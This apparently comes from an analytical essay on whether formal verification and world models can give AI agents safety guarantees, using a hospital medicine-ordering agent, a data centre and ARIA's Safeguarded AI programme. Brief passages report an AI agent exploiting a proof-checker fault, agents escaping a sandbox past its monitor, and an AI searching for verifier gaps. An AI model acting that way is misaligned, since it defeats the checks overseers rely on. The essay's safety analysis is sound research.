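The peak error bound for a linear plant assumes that the input never exceeds a known size. The hospital agent's inputs include messages from strangers, some of whom may be trying to defraud it. Capping the length of a message doesn't restrict what its sender can persuade the agent to do.

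Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people's behaviour nondeterministically. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe under all of them. This avoids having to predict what each person will do, but the set has to include whatever people actually do while staying small enough that at least some of the system's actions can be shown to be safe.

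Suppose a pedestrian stands half a second's walk from the path of a self-driving car, and the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the pedestrian might step out at any moment, the car must be able to stop within the distance it covers in half a second. Ignoring the car's length, its speed v in metres per second has to satisfy

```
0.2 v + v²/14  ≤  0.5 v,     so     v ≤ 4.2
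```

This is about 15 km/h. To justify driving at 50 km/h, the engineer has to assume that pedestrians don't step out right in front of cars. That is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence from observation, which can go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. In that case, deploying the system would invalidate the assumption behind its proof.

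A learned world model doesn't usually contain such assumptions in a form that anyone can check. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints often remain outside the model. For example, a model may have learned that collisions are more common in fog but be unable to predict how much less safe a particular car becomes as its sensors lose range.

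### Few outputs, in the same units as the limit

Balanced truncation can discard most of a building's states because the specification concerns only one air temperature. The reduced model's error of 0.2 °C can then be subtracted from the limit of 26 °C. The same applies to stock levels, where the limit and the error are both measured in packs. The requirement to "do no other harm" is different because it could involve almost anything in the hospital and has no unit.

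Model error and the risk of failure can sometimes both be expressed as probabilities. If a world model's predictions differ from reality by at most 0.001 in total variation distance over a whole run, its predicted probability for any event it describes is off by at most 0.001. An engineer can add 0.001 to the predicted probability of a failure to get an upper bound on the real one. This works only for events the model represents. If it has no variable for patient privacy, its error bound can't be used to bound the probability of a leak.

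Dalrymple and colleagues consider using neural networks inside a specification to recognise concepts such as harm. The specification then has its own error, and measuring that error requires people to agree on which cases count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that formally specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model.

Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. For other systems, Ammann would specify which situations to avoid instead of writing down everything that people value. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis gives the example of a limit on how much more likely a harmful outcome may be than if the agent did nothing. This helps, but someone still has to define the outcome and estimate what would happen if the agent did nothing.

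### A data centre that met most of the conditions

In *Reduced-Order Models*, Ghosh (2026) makes the best case for applying reduced-order methods to AI. Ghosh argues that reduced-order models have had the same parts as a world model for decades, plus a verification layer that learned world models lack. The reduced state corresponds to the latent code, and the model predicts how that state responds to control actions. Before a controller acts on a prediction, the verification layer estimates how wrong that prediction could be.

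Ghosh's main example is a data-centre cooling system from the early 2010s. Engineers recorded air temperatures at about a hundred points and used proper orthogonal decomposition to summarise them in ten numbers or fewer. The model predicted how the temperatures would respond to different air-conditioner settings, and an optimiser chose among those settings. In tests on the real equipment, this cut cooling energy by tens of percent.

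For settings and heat loads within the range of the recordings, the certified error was a few percent. Outside that range it rose to about 10%, with larger errors in some places, and the engineers trusted such predictions for only tens of seconds. Ghosh considers this a strength because the system identified in advance where its predictions would become unreliable. He proposes the same test for any model that controls critical equipment, which must either predict the result of each action within a certified tolerance or refuse.

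The data centre model lacks the guarantee that balanced truncation provides. Ghosh reports its error of a few percent "at high confidence", which is weaker than a bound for every allowed input. The larger local errors also matter, because a server can overheat even when the average temperature is safe. The reduced model came from measurements, so its error figures account for leaks and other peculiarities of the building that equations might miss. But engineers had to calibrate it for that building, and nobody showed that the method worked in a second one.

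Ghosh seems right that learned world models have no comparable layer. He cites a recent theorem that one type of encoder recovers the true variables of its environment, but only if these are Gaussian and follow fixed dynamics with additive noise. Even then, the theorem does not bound the error of any particular prediction. Still, much of the success in the data centre came about because the system being controlled had a few adjustable settings, temperatures that a few patterns could describe, and a limit expressed in degrees.

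Ghosh's most practical suggestion is to have a learned model propose actions and use a reduced-order model to accept or reject them. This could protect the hospital's vaccine cold store. It wouldn't help with the agent's negotiations, because nobody has a reduced-order model of how suppliers behave.

### Learning a model that a verifier can use

Delgrange's 2026 programme starts from the learning side. The agent's rewards come from a formal specification, a verifier checks the agent's policy during training, and the agent keeps updating an estimate of its world model's error. When the agent meets a new situation, a language model writes a small program describing it, and a standard model checker tests plans against that program.

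His example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that looks fast and safe in its world model, but the recordings contain no forklifts there because the robot has rarely used that route. The verifier should therefore mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data.

This is a sensible response to the way planners exploit model errors, and it is more cautious than trusting a good average. But it is hard to know when the data are sufficient. To show with 95% confidence that a forklift appears on fewer than one trip in a thousand, the robot needs about 3,000 trips without seeing one, and the traffic has to stay the same during those trips. The program written by the language model doesn't remove this problem. If it leaves out forklifts, the model checker will correctly prove that the robot can't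 collide with one in the program, even though the robot could still collide with a real one.

Delgrange presents this as an agenda and acknowledges that the generated programs may contradict themselves and that repeated verification may be too slow. He also describes a method that accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under every model consistent with the data. This is close to what a safety proof requires, but the versions with such guarantees need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

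### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to take experts years.

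EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. The proofs show that each program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could not establish this.

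A proof can cover them all by using an invariant, which is a property that holds when the program starts, survives every step and rules out a crash. No error builds up from step to step, because the proof follows the modelled machine exactly. Software therefore doesn't need dynamics that forget errors, and it meets the other conditions unusually well:

| Condition | Software library | Data-centre cooling | Agent ordering medicines |
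|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | A model of the processor and of Linux | None, but many measurements | None |
| Errors die out | Not needed | Partly; trusted for tens of seconds outside the recorded range | Often not |
| Bounded inputs | Under 64 MB | Settings and heat loads near those recorded | Daily use perhaps, messages no |
| Few outputs | Crash or no crash | Temperatures | Stock levels, but also money, privacy and health |
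| Limit and error in the same units | No error to subtract within the model | Degrees | Packs for stock, nothing for harm |

Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid step and the AI can try again. Kleppmann's view that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker is a little too optimistic. Kang and Kim (2026) report in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed four faults in 2026 that could have let invalid proofs through. AI testing found at least three of them, and an OpenAI agent used one to prove a contradiction. The problem is manageable, since a second, independent checker would catch most such errors.

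Kang and Kim list four assumptions that a safety proof depends on but can't establish. The checker must work correctly, and the underlying mathematics must be consistent. The formal definition of safety must express what people mean by it, and the model in the proof must match the deployed system. An attacker can directly test whether the model matches the system. In July 2026, agents built on an OpenAI model escaped from a sandbox through a path that its monitor didn't cover.

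AI-written proofs do little to make a model match reality. In the medicine room from the first section, the modelling error was 1.2 °C. If proofs became so easy to produce that engineers could always check the full model, they would avoid the reduction error, but the modelling error would remain. A room that peaks at 25.0 °C in the full model may still reach 26.2 °C in reality, which is above the limit of 26 °C. The proof of the hospital's stock rule takes only a line of arithmetic, so AI can hardly make it easier. Whether the rule works depends on the assumptions that the hospital uses 40 packs a day, which could fail in an epidemic, and that delivery takes 10 days, which could fail after a factory fire.

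Dickson makes a similar point about the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that the lander's software was free of certain bugs, but the proof covered neither the hardware nor the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, about 20% of the risk comes from software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

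AI might also help to build better models. Ammann expects it to draft models, suggest corrections and find cases that people have overlooked, with humans auditing the result. Dickson doubted in 2024 that this would help before superintelligence, arguing that human-level AI would only add more experts to problems on which experts had already spent millions of hours. That now looks too pessimistic about drafting models, because AI agents write software much faster than people do. The doubt may still be justified where data is missing, since reasoning faster doesn't help AI find out how often a supplier delivers late if nobody has kept records.

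In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that approaches based on specifying correct behaviour face fundamental limits, partly because even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. Verifying a ReLU network is also NP-complete, and tools still solve many useful instances. The computational objection therefore seems weaker than the one about modelling.

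### Do narrow domains suffice?

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several safety methods. Ammann doesn't expect it to solve all of AI risk, and thinks it suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. They disagree about how much safety would come from using it in those domains.

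Ammann argues that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would reduce the damage that criminals or rogue AI systems could do. Hatfield-Dodds replies that explicit, verified software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will still use unverified systems for much of their work. He also thinks that limiting AI to the role of a tool is unstable, because someone can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and feeding the answer to a robot.

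Both can be right. Verifying a power grid makes it harder to attack, whatever general agents people deploy elsewhere, but it proves nothing about those agents. The argument from narrow domains therefore comes closer to conceding that *general* agents can't have guarantees than to showing that they can.

### Who vouches for the full model?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather put that effort into asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues want human experts to audit the model and would use stricter models for engineered parts than for social ones. The Safeguarded AI thesis acknowledges that as proofs get larger, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must examine these carefully.

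Bridges show that models can help a lot without being perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. Dickson counters that structural models give estimates, not guarantees. Both descriptions are accurate, but bridges are an easy case because engineers know the equations, set a limit on the load, and can compare the stress in a beam directly with its strength.

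For an AI agent, the auditors would also need to know that the proof describes the system they are auditing. Dickson points out that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which could tie a proof to a particular program and chip. Neither could show that the proof's description of a hospital matches the one where the agent works.

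### Do refusals leave a useful system?

Dalrymple argues that a verifier can compute sound bounds for a simplified model, such as an interval Markov decision process, even if the detailed model has infinitely many states. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier rejects the policy, so the system is useless rather than dangerous. He doesn't expect current model-checking methods to scale well, and he thinks the hard problem is developing a good framework for building world models out of parts.

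The argument is correct for reduction error, because the bounds are sound with respect to the detailed model. But if that model leaves out a hazard, the verifier may approve a dangerous plan, and rejecting more plans can then increase the share of approved plans that are dangerous. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's plans is safe and passes the check, while one in 100,000 is dangerous and passes because the model omits the hazard. If the agent keeps submitting plans until one passes, about 1% of approved plans are dangerous. If looser bounds then reject 99% of the safe plans that used to pass but none of the dangerous ones, the share rises to half.

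Ammann offers a partial defence against an AI that searches for such gaps. If the verifier accepts only a provably unique solution, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which leaves it one bit of influence. This might work for a well-defined calculation, but a hospital has many acceptable ways to order medicines. Ammann therefore also allows a looser version that limits the AI's choice among solutions.

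Refusing a plan is also only safe if doing nothing is safe. A data centre has to keep cooling its servers, and a car at full speed can't stop making decisions, so both need a safe backup. With a backup such as the emergency order, refusals are tolerable and the system can still be useful. But if there is no safe backup and the verifier refuses most plans, its owner will be under pressure to loosen the limits or switch the verifier off.

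### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's programme is the largest test of these ideas described here. The £59 million programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under quantitative guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only with such guarantees.

The programme has changed course twice. It first dropped a plan to fund a team to train specialised AI. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. According to ARIA's programme page, the programme later cancelled its second call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. A gatekeeper can protect people from a model only if they can't use the model without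 it, and the stated reason for the change was that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that link parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA now invites some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The attacks can expose behaviour that the models left out. As of August 2026, ARIA was reviewing applications in quarterly batches and expected to fund only a small number. ARIA lists energy, transport and medical devices for later. For scientific models of the climate or the economy, the thesis suggests checking for consistency instead of correctness, which makes sense where no full model exists.

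First-round projects on physical systems will run to their planned end. One, led by the start-up HASH, addresses a problem similar to the hospital's. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners on AI tools to deliver more medicines on time. ARIA's description of the project doesn't yet include a certified bound on how much those models could differ from the real supply chain.
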